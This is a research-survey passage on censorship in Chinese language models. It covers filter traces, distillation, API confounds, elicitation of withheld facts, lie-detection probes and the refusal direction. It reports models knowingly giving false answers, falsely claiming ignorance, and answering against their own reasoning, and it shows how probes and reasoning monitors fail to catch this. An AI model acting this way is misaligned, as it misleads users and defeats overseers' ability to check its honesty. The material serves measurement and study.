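Filters often leave traces in the data a service sends to the user's browser. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic for five chatbots in March 2025: Baidu's chat service, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they chose 80 potentially sensitive questions and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each of the 240 versions five times, always in a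 new chat, and compared what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

The clearest sign of an imposed constraint is an answer that the service sends and then withdraws, like the vanishing replies that Radio Free Asia saw. When the researchers asked Qwen's service who leads China, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a content warning. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average almost as long as ordinary ones. When Baidu's service blocked an answer, it still sent the full text, but the page displayed only the opening words.

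A server error in place of an answer points to a filter that acts before the model replies. DeepSeek and Kimi sent a message labelled as a content filter where the reply would normally begin. Qwen's server rejected the request with HTTP status 400, the web's general code for a bad request, and a message that the input had failed an inspection. DeepSeek's page showed no warning when it blocked an input, so to users the block looked just like a refusal by the model.

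Some services send a stock reply instead of an error. Doubao sent a fixed apology all at once, along with a pop-up suggesting a change of subject. Ordinary answers arrive a few words at a time as the model produces them, so a whole sentence arriving at once suggests that software other than the model supplied it.

A filter can also interrupt a web search. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's service sometimes fetched search results and then stopped before sending any of an answer. Baidu's service also sometimes announced a search and stopped before returning results. When a block comes after the search, a forbidden page among the results may have triggered it, even if the service would have accepted the question and the model's own answer.

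Repeating a question helps to tell input filters from output filters. Services that blocked a question at the input stage did so on all five tries, except Baidu's, where the researchers saw only one input block. Output filters were much less consistent, and stopped the answer on all five tries for only 29 of the 349 questions they ever affected. An output filter reacts to the model's wording, which varies between tries, so getting an answer on some tries is poor evidence against a filter.

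The companies differed widely, although the same Chinese content rules apply to all of them. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These totals leave out refusals that the model wrote. The researchers picked questions likely to trigger censorship, so the totals are useful for comparing the services but don't show how often an ordinary user would be blocked. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same inputs in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, so the companies probably set up their English filters separately.

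### Signs of a refusal written by the model

The recordings also contain refusals that the server sent as normal, finished answers with no filter message. DeepSeek's service produced 36 of these, all with the same wording as the apology from R1's downloaded weights. Stock wording alone therefore doesn't show where a refusal comes from.

Model-written refusals were less consistent than input blocks. Questions that drew at least one such refusal drew them on an average of three tries out of five. A model that declines a question with probability 0.6 will decline it five times in a row with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, so five identical refusals are evidence of a filter but not proof, because a model can also learn to refuse nearly every time.

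Answers that repeat the official line are easier to trace to a source. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. One of the five answers described a normal rotation of officials, and the other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The first answer was specific to the question, so a filter that only deletes text or inserts a fixed message could not have written it. Such answers usually point to the weights or the system prompt.

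Another sign is that R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, left the reasoning section empty in the censored responses Naseh and colleagues collected. They also gave R1 translated versions of 1,965 articles that censors or platforms had removed from the Chinese internet, together with 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and asked it to summarise or translate them. They saw no censorship in these tasks. A keyword filter would probably have reacted to the same names in any task, whereas a model that learned its restriction from questions and answers may apply it mainly to questions.

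### "Global" and "local" censorship

All major developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons. Naseh and colleagues call a restriction *global censorship* if R1 shares it with comparison models from other developers, and *local censorship* if it is specific to R1. "Local" here does not refer to running a model on a local computer.

An earlier public collection of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party shows why evaluators need the distinction. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Anyone using the collection to measure Chinese political censorship would have mostly measured ordinary safety training. Raw refusal counts can also understate censorship, since Chinese models are more permissive than many American ones in general use, according to Interconnects'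 *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*.

To isolate local censorship, the researchers studying R1 took 96 topics from an archive of deleted Chinese articles kept by the news organisation China Digital Times. They gathered questions about these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. They put the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

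R1's censorship rate on this collection is 100% by construction, so it doesn't measure how restricted R1 is. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% of them on 86 topics. The lowest rate was 66.67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign, which led to a famine.

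The result depends on the choice of comparison models. If all three American models share a political restriction, this method classes it as global and removes it from the test. An evaluator who used three Chinese comparison models might remove questions about Taiwan for the same reason. Including models from several countries reduces the problem.

The collection also shows how much a restriction can vary between closely related models:

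| Model | Connection with R1 | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose model that contributed to R1's training | 13.40% |
| Six distilled models from DeepSeek | Trained on R1's outputs | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, downloaded copy | Separate model from Alibaba | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

V3 gave 1,296 stock positive answers and 48 refusals, most of them about the Tiananmen crackdown. The gap suggests that much of R1's restriction entered during its own later training. But some of the gap arises because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored. This excluded any that V3 alone would have censored, which makes R1 look stricter by comparison. The researchers also ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which could have added restrictions.

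R1's censorship also varied by language. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The weights can produce such a gap, so an evaluator can't infer a filter just because a chatbot answers more freely in one language.

### What distilled models inherit

DeepSeek trained its six smaller, distilled models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, but they inherited hardly any of R1's political restrictions. The few exceptions mostly involved Tiananmen. In one, a distilled model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 and gave R1's stock apology. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored replies may have slipped into the training examples.

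A model easily picks up a restriction when its training examples contain it. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The resulting model gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. It also censored some replies on other Chinese political topics.

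With only ten added examples, the rate was 82%. It rose to 98.5% when all ten ended in the same apology, probably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn than a varied one. This would also explain why model-written refusals so often look like automatic messages. Developers who want reliable refusals have a reason to use one wording in training.

More recent evidence also suggests that models inherit restrictions unevenly. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an open DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is only one question, but the result fits the earlier figures. Descent from a restricted model is a reason to test for the same restriction, but only weak evidence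 that it is present.

### Evidence from APIs

Many evaluators test models only through an API, which is cheaper than running a large model themselves but makes it harder to locate a restriction. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese and English. All the requests went through OpenRouter, a company that forwards them to various hosts. To pass a question, a model had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty and avoid phrases associated with Beijing's position. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's legislature, judged the answers and had a second reviewer check the doubtful ones.

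Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages. It replied to some questions that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. For others, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and a question about the date of Taiwan's National Day, the API returned HTTP 400 errors. Ko attributes the errors to a server-side filter. This is likely because Qwen's chat service used the same code for blocked inputs in 2025. But the code covers many kinds of bad request, and only the accompanying message can confirm the reason.

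The benchmark counted both errors and official-line answers as failures. That is reasonable for judging whether the service is suitable for users in Taiwan, but locating the restriction requires separate counts, because an error doesn't show what the model would have written. The official-line answers do show what the model can produce, though a system prompt added by a host could have contributed to them.

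Ko's comparison between languages uses only ten questions, too few to establish much. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English. It passed four only in Chinese and none only in English, so McNemar's statistic is $4^2/4 = 4$, which Ko reports as a significant difference with $p = 0.046$. That $p$-value relies on an approximation that works badly with four disagreements. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The data therefore give little support to Ko's suggestion that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models to promote Beijing's views to English speakers.

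SpeechMap, which tracks how models handle requests for help with controversial speech, had already inferred that Alibaba applied an extra layer of censorship, because the commercial Qwen-Max returned many API errors in May 2025. The anoni.net digest *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026, English edition) reports that the open Qwen3 models in the same comparison censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and only in some cases in Finnish.

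This comparison changed the model as well as the host. Alibaba hadn't released Qwen-Max's weights, so people outside the company could run it only through the API. The errors are good evidence that a filter existed, especially alongside Ko's similar observation nine months later. But subtracting the open models' rate from Qwen-Max's rate would not give the filter's effect, because the two sets of weights may differ as much as R1's and V3's did.

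Errors can also come from an overloaded server or a usage limit. An evaluator can check for these causes by mixing harmless questions in with the sensitive ones and repeating the failed requests later. If only the sensitive questions fail, and they fail every time, a filter is by far the best explanation.

SpeechMap had collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models when it looked for a new AI model to judge them. It found that any two judge models disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual responses, although many gave similar overall scores. Such random errors may have little effect on an overall refusal rate, but they matter more in a paired comparison, because each wrong verdict can create a false disagreement between two hosts. Human reviewers should check at least the responses where the hosts seem to disagree. SpeechMap also required a judge whose own API never returned moderation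 errors, since a filtered judge would fail on the most sensitive material.

In October 2026, CBS News reported on research into Qwen, a freely downloadable model that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use. Qwen didn't acknowledge the Tiananmen crackdown or the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS News calls the model "programmed for censorship". Such behaviour in a downloaded copy can't come from the company's servers, but it could come from slanted training data without any deliberate restriction.

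The measured rate of censorship or bias also depends on what evaluators ask, and neither of the two figures here describes Qwen models as a whole. Mills (2026) reports in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* that tests by Hirundo in the same month found censorship or political bias in nearly 90% of a Qwen model's responses on sensitive geopolitical topics. On a 500-question benchmark that Hirundo built, the figure for the coding model Qwen3-Coder was 46.6%, according to the anoni.net digest.

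### What spoils the comparison

The most damaging mistake is to compare two different models that share a name, such as the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and one of its distilled versions. Someone who compared DeepSeek's app with a distilled version would conclude that a filter caused nearly all the censorship, even though the full model's weights could have produced most of it.

Versions also change over time. Ablove and colleagues recorded traffic in which Qwen's page requested a model labelled "latest", and a company can point such a label at new weights at any time. The evaluator should query all the hosts in the same week and note the exact version where the service provides it.

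Hosts often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes every probability the model computes. This will probably have little effect on a question the model nearly always refuses, but it can matter for one the model refuses about half the time. Running the compressed and full versions on the same machine would show how much of any difference between hosts comes from compression.

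An outside host may have its own system prompt or filter, so a refusal on Azure or OpenRouter doesn't necessarily come from the model's weights, even though the original developer's servers weren't involved. SpeechMap, which tests many models this way, considers the quality of outside hosts for open models unreliable. The safest baseline is a copy that evaluators run themselves and whose complete input they can inspect.

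The settings for random sampling should match as well. The main one, *temperature* $T$, changes the probability $p_k$ of each possible next token to

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a reply can begin only with an apology, at probability 0.6, or with an answer, at probability 0.4, the model apologises 60% of the time at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.6$, the setting Naseh and colleagues used for QwQ and the distilled models, it apologises about 66% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. Two hosts with identical weights but different temperatures could therefore show refusal rates of 60% and nearly 100% on the same question.

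Web search causes a similar problem, because a downloaded copy can't search by default. Ablove and colleagues left search available in all five services. Excluding inputs that the service had already blocked, DeepSeek's app answered 22.4% of questions when it completed a search and 88.3% when it skipped one. Search results may have triggered the filter, or the app may have searched more often when a question was sensitive. An evaluator can remove this uncertainty by turning search off in the app or giving the local copy the same search results.

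That study also tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found no differences by location in how they implemented their blocks. The researchers caution that the services change quickly, so this may not hold for current versions. Lin recommends that anyone who describes a model's capabilities also specify the surrounding software, the tools and the sampling method. A report on censorship should do the same and add the date, the language and the exact model version.

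### Closed models

When a company keeps its weights private, only the company can run the model with the filters switched off, but outsiders can still learn something from deleted answers. The Qwen service that Ablove and colleagues tested ran Qwen-2.5 Max, a closed model. Its deleted answer about China's leader shows that the model, with whatever system prompt it had, would name Xi Jinping. Deleted answers are not a fair sample of the model's behaviour, because the filter removes only answers that contain something forbidden.

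Blocked inputs reveal much less. Qwen's service blocked 33 of the 240 questions on all five tries before the model produced anything, which makes 165 of 1,200 attempts, or about 14%. The traffic can't show whether the model would have answered these questions factually, given the official line or refused. An outsider can therefore only estimate a range for how often the model itself refuses. The range runs from the rate if the model would have answered all 165 attempts to the rate if it would have refused them all, so it is about 14 percentage points wide before any allowance for chance.

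Testing an open model from the same company does little to narrow the range. DeepSeek's R1, V3 and distilled models had censorship rates from 100% to less than 1% on the same questions. Closed models from American companies present the same difficulty. If one of their services responds to a political question with an error or a stock refusal, an outsider can look for signs of a filter but can't remove it to see what the model would have written.

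A company could settle the matter by giving auditors access to the model without its filters and system prompt. The auditors could then ask the public and unfiltered versions the same questions and fill in the paired table. They would also need some assurance that both versions have the same weights. They could partly check this by comparing answers to harmless questions, where the filters shouldn't interfere and the answers should differ only by chance.

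## Testing whether a model knows what it does not say

A restriction that remains in a downloaded copy of a model comes from training, which can lead the model to leave out a fact in two ways. The model may never have learned the fact, for instance because its developer's data filters excluded the websites that reported it. Or it may have learned the fact in pre-training and then learned in post-training to withhold it. A user who asks about June 1989 could get the same vague reply in either case.

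Evaluators need to separate ignorance from withheld knowledge because they involve different stages of training. Ignorance suggests a gap in the training data, and no question will elicit a fact that the weights don't contain. When a model withholds a fact it knows, that usually suggests post-training, and asking another way may elicit the fact.

Getting a model to state what it knows but doesn't normally say is called *elicitation*. In an early example, Rager and Bau intervened in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, which normally gave a stock reply about Tiananmen Square. The model then described students and workers demanding free speech and democratic government, the declaration of martial law, and casualties in the thousands. One transcript can show that a model knows something about an event, but measuring how much it withholds requires many questions and a list of facts to check the answers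 against.

### Counting the facts a model holds back

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for two of Alibaba's downloadable models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Xi Jinping, the Great Leap Forward and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another OpenAI model scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They tuned their methods on 10 of these and tested them on the other 90.

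The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered every question 20 times. Other models split these answers into single claims, merged the duplicates and checked whether each claim was true. A claim had to appear in at least three of the 20 answers to be kept. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. One is that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

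Each Qwen model then answered each question ten times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies. It first picked out the refusals. It gave every other reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether the reply mentioned, contradicted or omitted each reference fact.

The researchers also pooled the ten replies to each question. A fact counts as recovered if more replies state it correctly than contradict it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true. For example, if two replies correctly give 1996 as the year Li left, one gives 1999 and seven give no date, the fact counts as recovered. The pooled figure therefore measures what a persistent questioner could learn, which is usually more than a user would learn from one reply.

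| Model | Facts recovered | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as released | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, as released | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, after honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The honesty training was a short round of fine-tuning on conversations about other subjects, such as a student who wants to pass an English test. In each conversation, the assistant gives a reply that may be deceptive, and the user asks whether it was fully honest. The model learns to answer that question truthfully.

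This training raised the smaller model's share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%. The shares of contradicted and unmentioned facts each fell by about 23 points, so the model had been both misstating and omitting facts it could report. The average share of facts mentioned in a single reply rose from 14% to 52%.

The larger model had less room to improve, and other kinds of elicitation worked better on it. The researchers tried instructions to be honest, example answers, changes to the way a reply begins, edits that weaken refusals, and direct changes to the model's internal activity. The best of these recovered about 86% of the facts from Qwen3-32B.

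Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. The share of facts recovered rose from 26% to as much as 92% for an updated version of R1, from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. These larger models therefore also withhold facts on this scale.

### Why the facts must already have been in the weights

A fact in a model's reply can come from the question, a search or the weights. The questions were the same before and after the honesty training, and the models had no search. The training changed the weights, but its text, such as a conversation about an English test, contained nothing about the 12 topics. So the model must have learned the date Li Hongzhi left China earlier, and the training made it more likely to state it. Qwen3-32B also wrote the target answers in the training conversations, so the facts can't have come from an American model's answers.

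The share of contradicted facts fell by more than half, which is evidence against lucky guessing, since more guessing should have produced more errors. Guessing could still explain some of the facts the model mentioned. Some are easy to guess, such as that Charter 08, a manifesto co-written by the dissident Liu Xiaobo, called for democratic freedoms in China, and a model that gave longer answers would mention more of them. An evaluator could strengthen the case that the model knew the facts by counting dates, names and places separately, since a model is unlikely to guess those.

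It is less clear what the training changed. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the synthetic set of task instructions, also made the models more truthful on the ten tuning questions, although Alpaca wasn't designed to teach honesty. When the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model, the benefit disappeared. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that ordinary chat training may undo some of the censorship training or encourage honesty in general. They also suggest that the original Alpaca data may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values".

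That last possibility doesn't weaken the evidence of knowledge, because instructions for everyday tasks are unlikely to have taught the model facts about Falun Gong. But it means a higher honesty score could partly reflect a change in whose account the model gives. Example answers pose a similar problem. Placing unrelated chat replies before the question produced most of the improvement that factual examples did, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the model's tendency to withhold information, without making it more inclined to be honest.

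### Weak points in the fact list and the questions

The reference facts came from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, so the test partly measures agreement with that model's account. Many of the facts are easy to check, such as the charge on which China prosecuted Liu Xiaobo, but others are closer to judgements. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police action in a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. A model could know every detail of the incident and still lose credit for describing its effects differently. GPT-4.1-mini's own score of 97.8% is also partly circular, because it was tested against its own answers.

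The researchers looked for questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so its 22% rate of contradicted facts doesn't describe its answers about China in general. Their selection also favoured questions that drew false answers over ones the model always refused, because a refusal scored 50 and a falsehood 0. They expect that removing refusals alone would help a lot on a test made up of questions the model always refuses.

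When questions are chosen for having the worst scores over only five tries, some of those scores are low partly by chance, and they tend to improve on a second try even if the model is unchanged. The researchers avoided this bias by generating new answers for the baseline. The rise from 26% to 73% is therefore a fair comparison on these 90 questions, though neither figure would apply to a random set.

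No method eliminated the falsehoods. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted a fifth of the facts. It may have withheld those facts in a way that was harder to overcome, or it may have learned only a false version from state media. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Recovering a fact is good evidence that the model knows it, but failing to recover one is only weak evidence of ignorance, since another method might still succeed.

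A comparison with equally obscure facts on harmless subjects would help. If a model could give the dates of minor events in Brazil but no method brought out similar details about Tibet, a gap in the training data would become a more likely explanation.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

A model can also reveal knowledge by recognising a false statement, even if it wouldn't state the true one. Casademunt and colleagues used the earlier scores to sort replies from the unmodified Qwen models into truthful and untruthful. Truthful replies had an honesty score above 50, mentioned more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none. Untruthful replies scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts. The researchers left out replies that fit neither definition.

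They then showed each reply to the model that had written it, but presented it as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They asked GPT-4.1-mini the same question as a benchmark. In a second version, they asked the Qwen model directly whether its last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements. The table gives the share of replies that each judge flagged. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of untruthful replies flagged and the share of truthful replies not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%.

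| Replies from | Judge | Untruthful replies flagged | Truthful replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, told that another wrote the reply | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, asked about its own reply | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same model, told that another wrote the reply | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
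| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same model, asked about its own reply | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |

Qwen3-32B came within six points of the uncensored judge when the reply was attributed to another model. The gap for the smaller model was 13 points, mostly because it flagged too many truthful replies. It had produced few truthful replies, so its error rate on them is uncertain.

The smaller model flagged nearly all the untruthful replies when the researchers presented them as another model's work, but it reported a problem in only a fifth of them when asked about them as its own. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the weights and the replies were the same. The cause could be post-training that mainly shaped how the assistant speaks for itself, although a small model may also be bad at answering questions about its earlier replies.

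Self-judging does not test knowledge alone, because the judge had to consider accuracy, bias and evasiveness together. It could flag a reply for sounding like a government press release even if it had not learned the facts. A stricter test would have the model pick the correct answer from two equally fluent ones that differ in a single fact, such as the year Li Hongzhi left China.

### Training a truthfulness probe

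A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A probe for dishonesty computes a weighted sum of these numbers that tends to be higher when the model's output is false. Casademunt and colleagues built their probe in five steps.

1. They took 306 pairs of short conversations. In one pair, the assistant says both times that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The user has asked for accurate information in one conversation and for false information in the other. The statements were true and had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

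2. They ran the conversations through the model and recorded the activations at one layer while it processed the assistant's words. Since the words were identical within each pair, any difference had to come from the user's instruction.

3. They put the activations on a common scale, giving a list of numbers $z$ for each example, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The probe's score and its estimated probability of deception are
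$$s = w \cdot z + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$
With the label $y = 1$ for a deceptive instruction and $y = 0$ for an honest one, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to reduce
$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$
The last term, with $\lambda = 10$, discourages large weights that would fit quirks of the examples.

4. They tried ten wordings of the instructions and every layer of the model, and kept the combination that worked best on validation data. This data included replies to the ten political questions they had set aside, so the choice of probe wasn't entirely independent of the subject.

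5. They ran the probe on 10,000 ordinary Alpaca conversations and set a threshold $\tau$ that only 1% of them exceeded. The probe flags a new reply if $s > \tau$.

Suppose, for example, that $z$ has only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and $b = 0$. The score is $2 \times 1.5 - 0.5 = 2.5$. If 100 of the 10,000 ordinary conversations scored above 2.1, the threshold is 2.1 and the probe flags the reply.

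On the political replies, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7% for the smaller Qwen model, about the same as self-judging, and 71.3% for the larger one, Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, it flagged 86% of the untruthful replies but also 43% of the truthful ones. The threshold, which only 1% of ordinary chat exceeded, was far too low for this subject. The probe may have reacted partly to the political sensitivity of a topic, which true and false replies share.

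The validation scores are also a reason for caution. They are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen false reply scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance. On the ten political questions, the AUROC was about 0.55 for both models.

### What a probe may detect instead of falsehood

Later work gives more reason to doubt that a probe detects falsehood itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. They ran eight existing probes on the replies and on three tests that separated truth from things that usually accompany it. Every probe failed at least one of these tests. Many responded to whether a reply followed instructions or to how likely the model was to produce it.

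These confusions matter particularly for censored models, because training on the official line makes the official answer both likely and compliant with what the developer taught. A probe that had learned to detect likelihood or compliance instead of honesty could classify a false official answer as honest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related failure, in which probes worked almost perfectly on the kind of statement they were trained on but missed lies told to please the user.

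A false claim of ignorance is even harder to detect, because an honest "I do not know" can use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions they had earlier answered correctly. On one Llama model, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

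The researchers then compared the model's activity on questions it could answer with its activity on questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places. They followed both kinds of question with the same written denial, so the wording couldn't reveal which denials were lies. The measure separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Evaluators can't yet rely on this approach to decide whether a model that claims not to know about Tiananmen is telling the truth.

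A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on cases where the model answered as it should scored near zero at the final layer, which means they ranked the replies backwards. Probes trained on both obedient and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.000 at the same layer, so the information was there and the first probes had learned the wrong way to read it.

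### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can compare that reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. Using DeepSeek's API, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics as a social issue in China. The topics came from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

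Twelve of the sensitive topics, or 1.9%, produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these brought an error message about risky content, which suggests a service filter, and eight brought a blank reply. For the rest, the researchers split each topic's name into keywords and calculated

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}} \times 100.$$

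If the reasoning contains four of the keywords and the answer only one of them, the score is 25. The score was zero for 72 topics (11.1% of the set), where the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with the comparison topics. Scores on the sensitive topics were also lower overall, with $p = 0.001$ for specific events and $p = 0.029$ for general themes.

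These figures are better evidence of evasion than of hidden knowledge. The keywords came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that R1 had identified the subject. A detail that appears in the reasoning but in neither the question nor the answer, like the declaration of martial law in Rager and Bau's transcript, would be evidence of knowledge. The comparison group is also small. If R1 evaded 11.1% of all topics, sensitive or not, the chance of seeing no evasions in 20 topics would still be $0.889^{20} \approx 9.5\%$.

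Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt, treated the reply as the expected answer, and scored how similar its wording was to R1's actual answer, from 0 to 1. No pair scored below 0.40 on the comparison topics. Most of the 12 groups of sensitive topics had at least one pair below 0.40, although 11 had a median above 0.50. Words such as "government" and "transparency" often appeared in the expected answer but not in the actual one.

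V3 is a doubtful stand-in for an uncensored R1. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 has political restrictions of its own. R1 also writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, so V3's reply shows how a different model would respond to that reasoning. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective". V3 may have used these words because it was assessing a piece of text, in which case their absence from R1's answers has little to do with censorship.

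A model's reasoning and answer can also differ when politics isn't involved. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes models that were given a hint toward a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash identified option B as medically correct in its reasoning but answered D because the supplied answer key listed D. To attribute such a difference to political training, an evaluator would have to show that it is more common on sensitive topics about China than on harmless topics about China of similar difficulty.

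The method fails when there is no reasoning to read, as in the censored R1 replies that Naseh and colleagues collected. This problem may become more common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. A reasoning trace that shows no sign of withheld information is therefore poor evidence that the model has nothing to withhold.

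### Knowledge, belief and values

Showing that a model knows a fact is easier than showing that it believes the official version is false. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. If a model always gives the official line, this definition could count that line as its belief, and its false answers would then not be lies. Qwen behaved differently, sometimes giving the true account unprompted and usually recognising its own false answers when it thought another model had written them. A model that did neither might hold only the official account.

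Even clear evidence that a model is withholding knowledge is only weak evidence about its values. A model with a narrow rule about events in China and a model that defers to authority in every context could both hide the Tiananmen death toll, recover the same 73% of the facts after honesty training, and judge their own answers equally well.

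## Finding the restriction inside the network

If a model has learned a fact but withholds it, something in its weights must turn the question into a refusal or an answer that follows the official line. Researchers who have the weights can look for this step in the model's activations. They compare the activations on requests the model declines with those on requests it answers, then alter the activations and check whether the replies change. Truthfulness probes also use activations, but to detect false statements rather than the cause of a refusal.

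### The refusal direction

Let $h(x)$ be the list of activations at one layer just before the model begins its reply to a request $x$. Take a set $D$ of requests that the model declines and a set $A$ of requests that it answers. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, rescaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h(x) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

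García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, start from this definition in their work on Chinese models. The *projection* of a new request measures how far its activations lie along the direction:

$$s(x) = (h(x) - o) \cdot \hat r.$$

Here $o$ is a neutral reference point. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, set it to the average activations on requests the model might either decline or answer. A positive projection means the activations look more like those for declined requests.

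A layer of a small model such as Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model declines two requests with activations $(3, 6)$ and $(5, 4)$, and answers two with activations $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. The averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, which gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let $o$ be the midpoint of the averages, $(2.5, 3)$. For a new request with activations $(4, 3.5)$,

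$$s = 1.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.3.$$

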